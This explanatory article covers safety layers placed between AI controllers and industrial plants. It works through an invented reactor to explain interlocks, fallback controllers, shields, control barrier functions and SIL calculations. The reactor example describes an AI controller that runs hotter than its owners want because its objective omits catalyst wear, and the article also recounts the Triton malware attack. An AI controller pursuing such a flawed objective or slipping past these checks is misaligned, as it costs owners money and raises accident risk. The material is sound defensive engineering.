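# Independent safety layers beneath AI controllers: interlocks, fallback controllers and uncertainty gating

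## What sits between an AI controller and the plant?

Independent safety layers are protections that engineers place around an AI controller so that a bad choice by the AI need not cause an accident. The controller is a learned system that chooses settings for a running plant, such as a chemical reactor, a distillation column or the cooling system of a large building. Process plants had most of these protections, including automatic shutdowns, relief valves and conventional controllers, long before anyone used a neural network to control a plant. A few, such as checks on how far a model's predictions can be trusted, came with learned systems. How well the layers work depends a good deal on what the AI gets wrong and where in the plant it is connected.

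### The plant from the bottom up

The bottom layer is the equipment, such as vessels, pipes, pumps and heat exchangers. Sensors measure its temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and valves and motors change them. The basic control system sits above these and is the conventional automation that runs the plant from minute to minute. It mainly uses PID loops, each of which compares a measurement with a setpoint (the target value) and moves a valve according to the error's size, history and rate of change. If the setpoint is 80°C and the thermometer reads 82°C, the loop opens the cooling valve a little.

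*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) sorts the levels of control by speed. PID loops act within seconds. A supervisory level sets their targets, usually by model predictive control, which repeatedly computes the best next moves from a model of the plant. Above that, an economic optimiser works out the most profitable operating point every few hours or days. Machine learning can support or replace any of the three levels.

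The level at which an AI acts matters for safety because an AI that sets valve positions directly has no control loop beneath it to correct disturbances. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) put a language model in charge of a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, but gave it no access to the valves. The model could move nine setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops, start one of four prepared procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing. Its decisions came at least 15 minutes apart, while the loops underneath recomputed the valve positions every 36 seconds. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) used a similar arrangement on a simulated distillation column, where the language model sent two purity targets every five minutes. In both cases,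 a poor decision reaches the valves only through loops that keep correcting disturbances.

Both studies go beyond usual practice. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, says that language models are typically used in business networks and simpler predictive models closer to the equipment. It urges caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice.

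### How a learned controller chooses an action

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one such controller in unusual detail. It ran the chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning, at two real sites. Every five minutes the software took 50 plant measurements and generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, each a list of 12 settings such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. For each candidate, ten neural networks then predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes and 24 readings that had to stay within bounds.

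For each reading with an upper bound u, the software first kept only the candidate actions for which μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their spread and α is a caution factor, which the team set to 1. From the remaining candidates, it normally chose the one with the lowest μ + ασ for energy use, which favoured low predicted consumption and penalised disagreement among the networks. About one decision in twenty was an experiment to gather data, which favoured promising actions on which the networks disagreed.

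The method is a form of reinforcement learning, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes as training an agent to maximise the sum of its rewards over time. Here the reward was only negative energy use. Anything a reward omits has no effect on the agent's choices unless someone adds it as a constraint. In Luo and colleagues' case, the energy reward did not account for the need to avoid switching chillers on and off too often. The engineers limited switching to once every two hours and used a hand-written rule to decide how many chillers to run.

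### A reactor with a gap in its objective

The example throughout is an invented reactor with illustrative figures. An AI sets the reactor's cooling valve once a minute. The reactor normally runs at 80°C, has an operating limit of 95°C and shuts down automatically, or trips, at 100°C. With less cooling, it settles at a higher temperature and the reaction goes faster, so the plant makes more product with less coolant. The heat also wears out the catalyst, the material that speeds up the reaction, so the owners have to buy new catalyst sooner.

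The AI's objective includes product and coolant but not catalyst wear. In the table, wear doubles with every 10°C rise, and the last five columns are in units of money per hour.

| Valve opening | Settles at | Product | Coolant | AI's score | Catalyst wear | Worth to owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80°C | 100 | 12 | 88 | 20 | 68 |
| 50% | 86°C | 105 | 10 | 95 | 30 | 65 |
| 40% | 92°C | 110 | 8 | 102 | 46 | 56 |
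| 30% | 97°C | 114 | 6 | 108 | 65 | 43 |

Lower rows in the table have higher scores but are worth less. This is a flawed objective, a goal that differs from what the owners want, so a higher score can mean a worse result. The AI discards the 30% opening, which would break the 95°C limit, and chooses 40%.

### Three ways to go wrong

An AI controller's model can predict badly. It may forecast 92°C for the 40% opening, but the reactor heads for 99°C. Luo and colleagues found that their early networks often ignored the candidate action and predicted from the state of the plant alone. The training records came largely from a rule-based controller that had hardly varied its actions, so a network could fit them with low error without learning what the actions did. Such a network is of little use for choosing between actions.

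Software and sensors can fail even when the model is good. For example, a thermometer might read 4°C low, or a program might freeze and keep sending the same valve position. At the chiller plants, the team found sensors that had drifted, repeated a single value or gave physically implausible readings.

An AI controller can also competently pursue a flawed objective. In the reactor, the 40% opening is based on correct predictions, sound thermometers and working code. The forecasts would match the measurements, and a software test would find no bug. This case is hard for protections designed to detect malfunctions, because nothing in the AI is malfunctioning.

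Safety engineering has a category for harm without a fault. The National Academies distinguish functional safety, which deals with failures, from "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of a standard for road vehicles. That standard covers systems that work as intended but meet foreseeable misuse or situations beyond their capabilities. It fits the reactor better than functional safety does, but only loosely, because the reactor loses its owners money even in ordinary conditions.

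### The layers in the order in which they act

What the AI sends out is the proposed action, and what reaches the plant is the executed action. Between the two, and behind them, stand five kinds of protection:

1. An uncertainty gate looks at how reliable the model's estimate of an action's effects is, for instance at the disagreement among several networks. It rejects the action when the estimate is too uncertain.
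2. An action filter compares the proposed action, and sometimes its simulated consequences, with the operating limits, the bounds within which the AI is allowed to work. It passes the action, changes it or blocks it.
3. A fallback controller is a conventional or rule-based controller on standby, with switching logic that monitors the AI's signals and the state of the plant. When messages stop, a limit breaks or an operator flips the switch, it takes over from the AI, a step known as hand-back.
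4. An interlock monitors a single condition, such as a temperature above a threshold. When the condition holds, a fixed rule in hardware or simple logic prevents an action or forces a trip.
5. A safety-instrumented system monitors dangerous conditions through sensors of its own. When it detects one, its own logic moves its own valves and switches to bring the plant to a safe state.

The last two overlap. Minor interlocks are often built into the basic control system, while those that prevent accidents belong in the safety-instrumented system. An intervention is any instance of a layer changing, blocking or replacing the AI's action, including a trip.

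*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the wider sequence of responses when pressure builds up in a process plant. The basic control system tries to correct it first, then an operator responds to an alarm, then the process shutdown system acts, and finally a mechanical relief valve opens without any electronics. A demand is an occasion when the process needs a safety layer to respond.

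One reason not to leave all of this to the basic control system is that its designers have different priorities. Control Global's *The evolution of plant automation* notes that control functions often keep a plant running after a detected failure. Safety devices are designed to put the plant in a safe state instead. Lundteigen's example is a shutdown valve with a compressed spring that closes it when the power fails, though this causes some needless stops. Which state is safe depends on the plant. An oil and gas facility shuts down, while a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling running.

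The later layers are needed because the earlier ones don't catch every harmful action. In Alhazmi's simulations, an automatic screen tested each proposed setpoint change by simulating the next six hours. Even so, 3 of the 156 runs under a language model ended in a trip. In one of them, the plant would have withstood a disturbance without intervention, but the model made five moves in under six hours. Each move was acceptable on its own, but together they set off a slow oscillation that drained a downstream vessel until its low-level interlock stopped the plant.

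### One valve position on its way to the plant

Suppose the reactor is at 80°C with the cooling valve 60% open, and the AI proposes reducing the opening to 40%. The uncertainty gate checks this proposal first. The networks' forecasts for the final temperature run from 91°C to 93°C. The gate allows a range of up to 4°C, so the proposal passes.

The action filter applies two rules. The first requires the filter's own temperature forecast to stay below 95°C. It does, so the proposed valve position of 40% is acceptable as a final position. The second limits valve movement to 10 percentage points a minute, so the filter changes the proposed 40% to an executed action of 50%. The basic control system then drives the valve to 50%.

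The fallback controller, an ordinary PID loop with a setpoint of 80°C, stays on standby because the AI's messages are arriving on time and the reactor is well inside the recoverable set. This set contains the states from which the fallback controller can still avoid a dangerous condition. The safety-instrumented system takes no action because its own thermometer reads far below 100°C.

A minute later the AI proposes 40% again, and the filter passes it unchanged. The reactor warms to 92°C and stays there. The log records one intervention, which concerned the speed of the move, not the resulting temperature. The safety-instrumented system has had no demand, but the owners are 12 units an hour worse off than at 80°C.

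The same layers can respond to the other two faults. If the forecasts were wrong and the reactor climbed past 95°C, exceeding that limit would trigger a hand-back. If the AI's thermometer read 6°C low, the AI and any filter that shared the sensor would receive a reading of 93°C when the reactor was at 99°C, but the safety-instrumented system would still trip the reactor at a true 100°C.

### Limits inside the AI and checks outside it

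The 95°C limit applies twice in this example, once in the AI's own optimisation, where it ruled out the 30% opening, and once in the filter. These two checks fail in different ways, although they look alike on a diagram.

A constraint inside the optimisation protects the plant only if the software can enforce it. Luo and colleagues had 59 constraints on the settings themselves, which the software could guarantee because checking a setting against a bound needs no forecast. The 24 constraints on future readings would hold "if the prediction model is correct". The local building management system's own safety checks were therefore important, because it could modify an action before passing it to the equipment. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the same double check for Google's data centres.

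An uncertainty gate often falls on the inner side of this line, because it relies on uncertainty estimates from the AI's own networks. Rosenthal's filter, which contains no learned component, falls on the outer side. It copies the state of the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead under the proposed targets and tests the result against nine fixed constraints. If any constraint is violated, the filter substitutes the last target it accepted and records the reason.

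A safety layer that is separate from the AI controller can still share its errors, however. Alhazmi's screen stood outside the language model but ran on the same simulator that the model could consult, and Alhazmi says the screen is "not free of common-mode dependence on the model". This did no harm in the experiment because the simulator matched the plant exactly, including the active disturbance. No simulator matches a real plant that closely, so a single modelling error could lead the language model to propose a bad action and the screen to approve it.

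The outer checks must be independent of the AI controller, so that whatever makes it fail does not also disable them. A trip at 100°C with its own thermometer, logic and valve nearly meets this requirement, since it uses no forecast and takes no input from the AI. It works just as well when the AI's objective is flawed. But it responds only to temperature, so it would not prevent the owners' loss in the catalyst at 92°C.

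## How much protection does an independent interlock give?

An interlock that is fully separate from the AI controller can still fail when it is needed. Its thermometer may have stuck, or its valve may have seized since the last inspection. The protection it gives therefore depends on how reliable it is and how often it is needed. Engineers settle its reliability when they design it, but a new controller can change how often it is needed, even if the safety equipment stays the same.

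### From thermometer to shutdown valve

A safety-instrumented system performs one or more safety functions, each of which responds to a particular dangerous condition. Lundteigen describes one that protects a tank from high pressure. A dedicated transmitter measures the pressure and sends the reading to a computer called the logic solver, which compares it with a threshold set above the level that triggers the control-room alarm. If the pressure exceeds the threshold, the logic solver typically switches off the signal to a small electrically operated valve. That valve changes position, and the main shutdown valve closes.

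Because the trip works by switching a signal off, a cut cable or a power failure closes the valve. A transmitter that detects an internal fault can also send a value outside its normal range, which marks the reading as unreliable. The most dangerous faults give no sign. A shutdown valve that has seized open looks the same as a working one during normal operation, so technicians have to test it periodically.

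The reactor's trip at 100°C works in the same way, using a valve to cut off the supply of raw material. It is meant to prevent a runaway, in which the reaction produces heat faster than the coolant can remove it. All the reactor calculations that follow consider this accident.

### The four safety integrity levels

The usual measure of an interlock's reliability is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, divides this scale into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the ranges from Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026). Its last column is for functions that must act more than about once a year.

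| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a single safety function, not to a whole system. Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2 because they have several layers of protection that each reduce the risk. Railway signalling has to meet SIL 4 because no other system backs it up.

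The reactor's interlock has a failure probability of 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands, which is in the SIL 2 range. This could be the case if a hidden fault disabled the interlock once in 100 years on average, and technicians tested it once a year and repaired any fault they found. A fault would then stay hidden for six months on average, so the interlock would be out of order for 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the time. That is also the probability that it would be out of order when a demand occurred at a random moment.

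Lundteigen points out that the calculated probabilities do not cover every type of failure and depend on uncertain data and on assumptions about how well the tests work. Each SIL therefore also has requirements for the hardware, the software and the way people develop and maintain them. A mistake in the specification, such as a trip threshold that is 10°C too high, would be present at every demand, even if the equipment passed its annual test.

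### Layer of protection analysis

To find out whether a plant has enough protection, engineers often use layer of protection analysis. The method starts from a list of events that could lead to a given accident. This list usually comes from an earlier hazard study, in which specialists go through the plant section by section and ask what would happen with more flow, less flow, reverse flow and so on. For each event, the team estimates a yearly frequency and multiplies it by the failure probability of every layer that could stop it. The accident frequency F is the sum over all the events:

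F = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

Here fᵢ is the frequency of event i, and pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on are the failure probabilities of the layers that protect against it. The team compares F with the highest frequency that the company tolerates.

In Lundteigen's example, excess pressure in a tank causes an explosion, which should happen at most once in 10,000 years. The existing layers reduced the frequency only to once in 833 years. Adding a safety function with a failure probability of 0.05 divided that frequency by 20, to about once in 16,700 years.

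Under this method, the team may assign the basic control system a failure probability no lower than 0.1, because a lower figure would treat ordinary automation as equal to equipment that meets SIL requirements. If the control system itself started the event, the team enters a 1, which means no credit. So when an AI controller's own action starts the trouble, the control system that carries out the action does not count as a layer of protection. It would also be hard to justify much credit for an action filter or a fallback controller that runs on the same computers.

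### The reactor with and without the AI

Under its old controller, the reactor reaches 100°C once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The accident frequency is therefore 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one runaway in 2,000 years. The calculation needs no separate factor for the control system, because the 0.1 already includes only the times the control system failed to hold the temperature.

Now the AI takes over, and demands on the interlock rise to 2 a year. The accident frequency becomes 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 a year, or one runaway in 100 years. This is twenty times higher than before, although the interlock is just as reliable.

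The AI could cause this increase even if all its forecasts were accurate. A sudden upset has to add 20°C to reach the trip from 80°C, but only 8°C from 92°C, where the AI's flawed objective leads it to run the reactor. Suppose that upsets too fast for any controller to correct add 20°C or more once in ten years, and 8°C or more twice a year. The upsets are the same under both controllers, but the AI's higher operating temperature removes most of the margin for absorbing them.

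If the company tolerates one runaway in 1,000 years, the old arrangement meets that target, but the new one's runaway rate is ten times too high. The engineers could install an interlock that is ten times as reliable, or add another independent layer that fails one time in ten. They could also lower the AI's operating limit until the demands on the interlock fall to 0.2 a year. In this reactor, a lower limit would also save catalyst and reduce the number of shutdowns, since nearly every demand causes one.

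All of this assumes a known demand rate. According to Lundteigen, many companies use standard values based on expert judgement and operating experience. A new AI controller has no operating history, and a one-year trial is too short to provide one. Even if the true rate were 2 demands a year, about one in seven such trials would have no demands. The cautious approach is to assume a high rate at first, which raises the estimated cost of protecting the AI.

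### From low demand to high demand

The standards distinguish low-demand safety functions, which have to act at most about once a year, from high-demand ones, which have to act more often. Airbags and process shutdown systems are low-demand, and emergency stops on machines are high-demand. Lundteigen notes that engineers sometimes debate the threshold of one demand a year, and that it may have been a pragmatic choice. The AI raises the demands on the reactor's interlock from 0.1 to 2 a year, which moves it into the high-demand group.

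The two groups are measured differently because the frequency of demands affects whether a hidden fault is found in time. When demands are rare, a test will usually find the fault before the next demand, so protection depends on the share of time that the interlock is out of order. When demands are frequent, one will occur before the next test for most hidden faults. The standard therefore measures how often such faults occur, in dangerous failures per hour.

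The reactor's interlock develops a hidden fault 0.01 times a year, and each fault leads to an accident only if a demand arrives before the next annual test. At 0.1 demands a year, about 5% of faults lead to an accident. At 2 demands a year, arriving at random times, about 57% do. The accident frequency is then 0.0057 a year, about twelve times the original figure, although demands are twenty times as frequent. Simply multiplying the demand rate by the interlock's average probability of failure gives 0.01, which overestimates the risk. At higher demand rates, this method gives impossible results. Ten demands a year would give 0.05 accidents a year, five times the number of faults that could cause them. The number of faults limits the number of accidents only when the faults are hidden ones. If the interlock sometimes fails because an upset is too fast for it, the risk from those failures keeps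 rising in proportion to the demand rate.

If the AI makes demands on the interlock frequent instead of rare, the interlock's rating can also drop. The interlock was in the SIL 2 range when demands were rare, but its 0.01 hidden faults a year are about 1.1 per million hours, which is just inside the SIL 1 range for frequent demands.

### One fault in two layers

Multiplying the frequency of demands by the interlock's failure probability is valid only if the cause of the demand has no effect on the interlock. A common-cause failure breaks this condition because a single fault disables several components at once.

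Suppose the reactor's designers had saved money by connecting the interlock to the controller's thermometer. When this thermometer drifts low, the controller reduces the cooling and the reactor overheats. The interlock receives the same low reading and does not trip. If 5% of the original demands start this way, they lead to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 accidents a year, since nothing stops them. The other 95% add 0.095 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0005, for a total of about 0.0055 a year, eleven times the figure for a separate thermometer.

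| Reactor | Demands a year | Interlock's failure probability | Accidents a year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller, separate thermometer | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| AI controller, separate thermometer | 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Old controller, shared thermometer | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 180 years |
| Old controller, shared thermometer, better interlock | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 200 years |

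In the last row, the logic solver and the valve are ten times as reliable, but the risk falls by less than a tenth because almost all of it comes from the thermometer. A second thermometer would reduce the risk far more and cost less.

Lundteigen counts systems as independent only if each has its own sensors, logic solver and valves or switches. Real plants do not always meet this standard. In oil and gas facilities, the process shutdown system and the emergency shutdown system sometimes share a large shutdown valve, although each has its own small valve to operate it. The two systems are then only partly independent, because either can close the shared valve if the other's electronics fail, but neither can if the valve has seized. The reactor would have a similar weakness if its trip worked by opening the same cooling valve that the AI adjusts every minute. If that valve stuck at 20% open,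 it would cause the overheating and also prevent the trip from stopping it.

A shared power supply is often less serious, because many safety devices move to their safe position when the power fails. It becomes serious when the safe state needs energy. If the reactor's trip had to start an emergency cooling pump, one power cut could stop both the normal and the emergency cooling. Lundteigen's remedy is a local battery or another separate energy source.

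Software presents a different problem because two separate computers running the same faulty code will fail in the same way. Before the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays, and engineers could largely work out how they would behave from the wiring. Lundteigen writes that many specialists doubted whether programmable controllers were fit to replace relays, partly because a software fault can stay hidden until particular conditions trigger it. These doubts had some basis. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which relied on software in place of its predecessor's hardware interlocks, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. IEC 61508 now restricts how engineers may write safety software and advises them to avoid constructions that are hard to verify.

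Design assumptions are the hardest thing to keep separate, because they do not appear on any wiring diagram. Suppose that a runaway reaction begins at 110°C and that a trip takes two minutes to have any effect. Engineers set the trip at 100°C because the temperature had never risen faster than 3°C a minute, so the reactor would reach at most 106°C before the trip took effect. If an AI closed the cooling valve abruptly, the temperature could rise by 6°C a minute and reach 112°C, even though the thermometer, logic solver and shutdown valve all worked correctly.

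The action filter limits valve movement to 10 percentage points a minute, which might prevent such a rapid rise. But the interlock would then be effective only while the filter worked, so the two could no longer count as independent layers in the analysis.

### Shared networks and the Triton attack

The failures described so far happen by chance. An attacker with access to both the control system and the safety system can disable the interlock and then cause a demand on it. The probability of failure on demand is then close to 1, regardless of past test results.

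In 2017, attackers came close to having this ability at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers, and used it to install malware, now known as Triton or Trisis, on the controllers. Some of the controllers went into their safe state and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed found the malware. The safety controllers were separate from those that ran the process, but the workstation that could rewrite their logic was reachable over a network.

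CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) lists Trisis among the malware tailored to industrial systems. The guide recommends separating control systems from safety systems on the network, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the other. It also warns that "segmentation alone is not foolproof", because people can bridge a gap between networks, for instance with a portable drive, and administrators can misconfigure virtual barriers. CISA advises plants to keep checking and monitoring these boundaries.

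An AI controller makes the separation more important because it often brings new connections with it. In its 2025 principles, CISA warns about AI systems that open paths into the plant from the internet. It favours having the plant send data out without giving the AI lasting access to the plant's network. This works well for an AI that only gives advice. An AI that runs outside the plant and controls its valves needs a path for its commands, which an intruder might also use. The reactor's owners can accept such a path to the cooling valve only if it gives no access to the trip's logic or to the workstation that programs it.

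The threat is also growing. According to *Cyber chief*, a news release from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### What the standards require

Process plants mainly follow IEC 61511, a 2016 standard that applies the general rules of IEC 61508 to their industry. Its requirements for the safety system are the same whether the ordinary controller is a PID loop or a neural network. Lundteigen describes independence from other systems as a central requirement. The owner also has to record failures throughout the safety system's life, recalculate the failure probability, and test more often if that probability has become too high.

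These checks might not reveal the problem in the reactor. The interlock's failure probability would still be 0.005 after the AI was installed, so reviewers who examined only the safety equipment would find no change. To find the problem, the owners would have to reopen the original hazard analysis, which assumed that the old controller would place 0.1 demands a year on the interlock. CISA's 2026 guide recommends a formal process for every change to a plant's control technology, including a safety review of whether the change could affect safety systems or increase risk.

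The rules are much stricter for AI inside the safety system. According to Lundteigen, the current version of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit it. She reasons that learned systems lack properties the standard expects of safety software. Engineers specify a conventional safety function explicitly, whereas a learned system's specification is implicit in its training data. Reviewers cannot check the learned system's code line by line, and it may behave unexpectedly if the training data were incomplete.

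However, Lundteigen explains that if a plant is safe only as long as its controller keeps working, the controller falls within the scope of functional safety. This is normal for railway signalling and many machines. The same would be true of a chemical reactor that would run away within seconds of losing active control, too quickly for a trip to help. Its owners could not treat an AI in the control loop as ordinary automation with an interlock behind it.

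The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI inside safety functions, AI as a tool for designing them, and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, as in the reactor. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko.

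TR 5469 will be succeeded by TS 22440, a three-part technical specification with firmer status. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page on part 1, describes that part as a set of requirements. Like TR 5469, it will cover conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI. ISO/IEC proposed a second part with guidance, and the third will give examples of application. The comment period for the ISO/IEC committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. No part appears to have been published yet, so TR 5469 remains the document to use.

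### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

Several government bodies are writing about AI in industrial plants, but much of their work is at an early stage. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced that NIST, the US standards agency, would develop a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Their examples include AI optimisers that lose performance gradually under bad conditions while alerting human supervisors, and robots with predictable fail-safe controllers. NIST is also revising its guide to the security of industrial control systems, and ExecutiveGov, a news site, reports that the new version will cover AI.

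In April 2026, the NSA (2026) and partner agencies published advice on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The advice is of limited use for a reactor because it is about introducing such agents into IT environments, according to ASD's ACSC, the Australian agency that co-wrote it.

CISA's voluntary principles of December 2025 are still the most specific official advice. They state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because they can produce plausible but false output. This advice would rule out using a language model to trip the reactor, but would still allow one to work above a conventional safety system, as in Alhazmi's simulated plant, where the interlocks worked whatever the model did. CISA also advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

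In the same principles, CISA advises owners to add the new ways an AI can fail to their existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing it. It also advises them to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The reactor's hand-back at 95°C is such a threshold, and each time the fallback controller cools the reactor in time, it prevents a demand on the interlock. Manual control is a less reliable backup than it looks, because operators who rely on an AI for long periods can lose the skills to run the plant without it.

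## How is an AI's action corrected, blocked or replaced?

A hand-back at 95°C prevents a demand on the interlock only if the fallback controller still has time to cool the reactor. Temperature alone doesn't determine this, because a reactor at 94°C is in little danger if the cooling valve is wide open, but it may already be too late if the valve is shut. Action filters and fallback controllers therefore both let an action pass only if it leaves the plant in the recoverable set. They differ in how they check this and in what they send to the plant when an action fails the check.

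### The recoverable set

A plant can be within its limits and still be certain to break them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on protecting systems from untrusted controllers, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. The recoverable set excludes such states.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define the set formally. Let C be the states that break no limit, and let S₀ be a smaller group of states in which the fallback controller can hold the plant indefinitely. Write φ(t, x) for the state after t minutes of fallback control, starting from state x. The recoverable set over a period H is then

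R = { x : φ(t, x) is in C for all t from 0 to H, and φ(H, x) is in S₀ }

Without the condition on S₀, a plant could count as recoverable while heading for a limit it would break just after the period ended.

The set of recoverable states depends on the fallback controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small rover whose fallback brakes as hard as possible. At speed v with deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so its state is recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. Weaker brakes would lengthen the stopping distance and shrink the set.

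For the reactor, suppose that the temperature rises by 3°C a minute with the valve shut, a slower rise than in the earlier example of an abrupt closure. Full cooling removes 6°C a minute, and disturbances such as warmer feed add up to 0.5°C. If T is the temperature now and u is the valve opening, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open), the highest possible temperature a minute later is

T + 3 − 6u + 0.5

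This rough rule is for use near the limit, where it overestimates the temperature. In the earlier table, a 40% valve opening holds the reactor at 92°C, while the rule allows for a rise of up to 1.1°C a minute. Full cooling lowers the temperature by at least 2.5°C a minute, so if the cooling acts at once, a fallback controller that opens the valve fully can prevent a trip from any temperature below 100°C.

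### Clamps and rate limits

The simplest action filter is a clamp, which replaces any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. A rate limit clamps the change from one action to the next. Neither needs a forecast, and an engineer can verify either one by reading a few lines of logic.

Their weakness is that a fixed range has to suit the worst state of the plant. To rule out any rise in the reactor's temperature, a clamp would have to keep the valve at least 3.5/6, or about 58%, open. The valve normally stands at 60%, so the AI would have almost no room to close it, even at 80°C, where a few minutes of weaker cooling would do no harm. A looser clamp at 30% would let the temperature climb by up to 1.7°C a minute while the AI kept the valve there. A rate limit of 10 percentage points a minute would only delay the loss of cooling, since the AI could still shut the valve in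 six minutes.

A rate limit can even delay a corrective action. If the reactor is at 94°C and the cooling valve is 20% open, the limit lets the valve open to at most 30% in the next minute, and the temperature could reach 95.7°C. Engineers can avoid this by limiting only the moves that reduce cooling.

### Shields

A shield stores the actions that are acceptable in each state of the plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. If the valve opened at 97 litres, it could add 6 litres before it could close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres.

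Software finds such rules by treating the plant as a two-player game. One player chooses the flows, as unfavourably as the model allows, and the other chooses the valve settings. The software looks for every state from which the second player can avoid an overflow or an empty tank forever. These states form the recoverable set of the best possible fallback controller, and the shield bars only actions that could lead out of that set. The game for the tank has 602 states.

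A shield can be placed before the AI, where it gives the AI a list of allowed actions, or after it, where it replaces any unsafe action the AI chooses. For the second arrangement, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the AI send a ranked list of actions, from which the shield selects the highest-ranked safe one. This arrangement also works for an AI that has finished training and cannot accept a list of allowed actions, but an AI trained with it may keep proposing unsafe actions.

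A shield for the reactor could use openings in steps of 10 percentage points and keep the worst-case temperature a minute later at or below 95°C:

| Temperature now | Allowed openings |
|---|---|
| 91°C | 0% to 100% |
| 92°C | 10% to 100% |
| 93°C | 30% to 100% |
| 94°C | 50% to 100% |
| 95°C | 60% to 100% |

The closest published example to this reactor is a simulated chemical reactor. In *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) calculated the set of states within which a controller could keep the reactor indefinitely, and derived a backup table of actions from it. In a later version, *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023), a "Safety Supervisor" corrects the action if the predicted next state lies outside that set.

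Tables become impractical for larger plants. Ten measurements with 20 levels each give about ten trillion states. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, explains that the computation needed to find the safe states on a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Some shields tolerate a small risk instead of assuming the worst. Pranger and Könighofer's *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action's risk as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the safest available actions follow it. An action passes if its risk is below a threshold, which is 5% over 15 steps in one of the paper's code examples. That may be fine for the small grid worlds used to test the software, but it would be far too lax for the reactor. Because the threshold limits the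 risk of each decision and not the total over a day, an action with a just under 5% chance of causing an immediate trip would pass, and so would another a minute later.

### The smallest correction

At 94°C the shield above has to impose an opening of 50%, because its steps are coarse. Optimisation can find the exact value. The filter solves

u* = argmin (u − u_AI)², subject to T + 3 − 6u + 0.5 ≤ 95 and 0 ≤ u ≤ 1

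where u_AI is the proposed action and u* is the executed one. Suppose the AI proposes an opening of 0.2 at 94°C. The temperature could then reach 94 + 3 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 96.3°C. To stay at or below 95°C, u has to be at least 2.5/6, so the filter raises the opening to about 0.42. A proposal of 0.7 would pass unchanged.

Schoellig and colleagues give the general form, which uses a control barrier function b. This function measures the safety margin and is zero at the edge of the safe set:

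u* = argmin ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x))

The function f predicts the next state, and α determines how much of the margin b a single step may use. For the reactor, b is 95 − T. If α(b) = b, one step may use the whole margin, which gives the rule above. If α(b) = b/2, one step may use only half, so the temperature may rise from 94°C to at most 94.5°C, and the valve must be at least 50% open. The temperature then approaches the limit more gradually, but the AI has less freedom farther from it. At 90°C, the AI may shut the valve under the first rule but must keep it at least 17% open under the second.

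The method requires every point in the safe set to have a safe action. The reactor meets this condition because full cooling at 95°C brings the temperature down to 92.5°C or lower. If deposits in the cooling pipes halved the cooling, the temperature could rise from 95°C to 95.5°C even with the valve fully open, and 95 − T would no longer be a valid barrier function. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main challenge is constructing a barrier function that remains valid when the valves and motors have limited power, while using one is easy.

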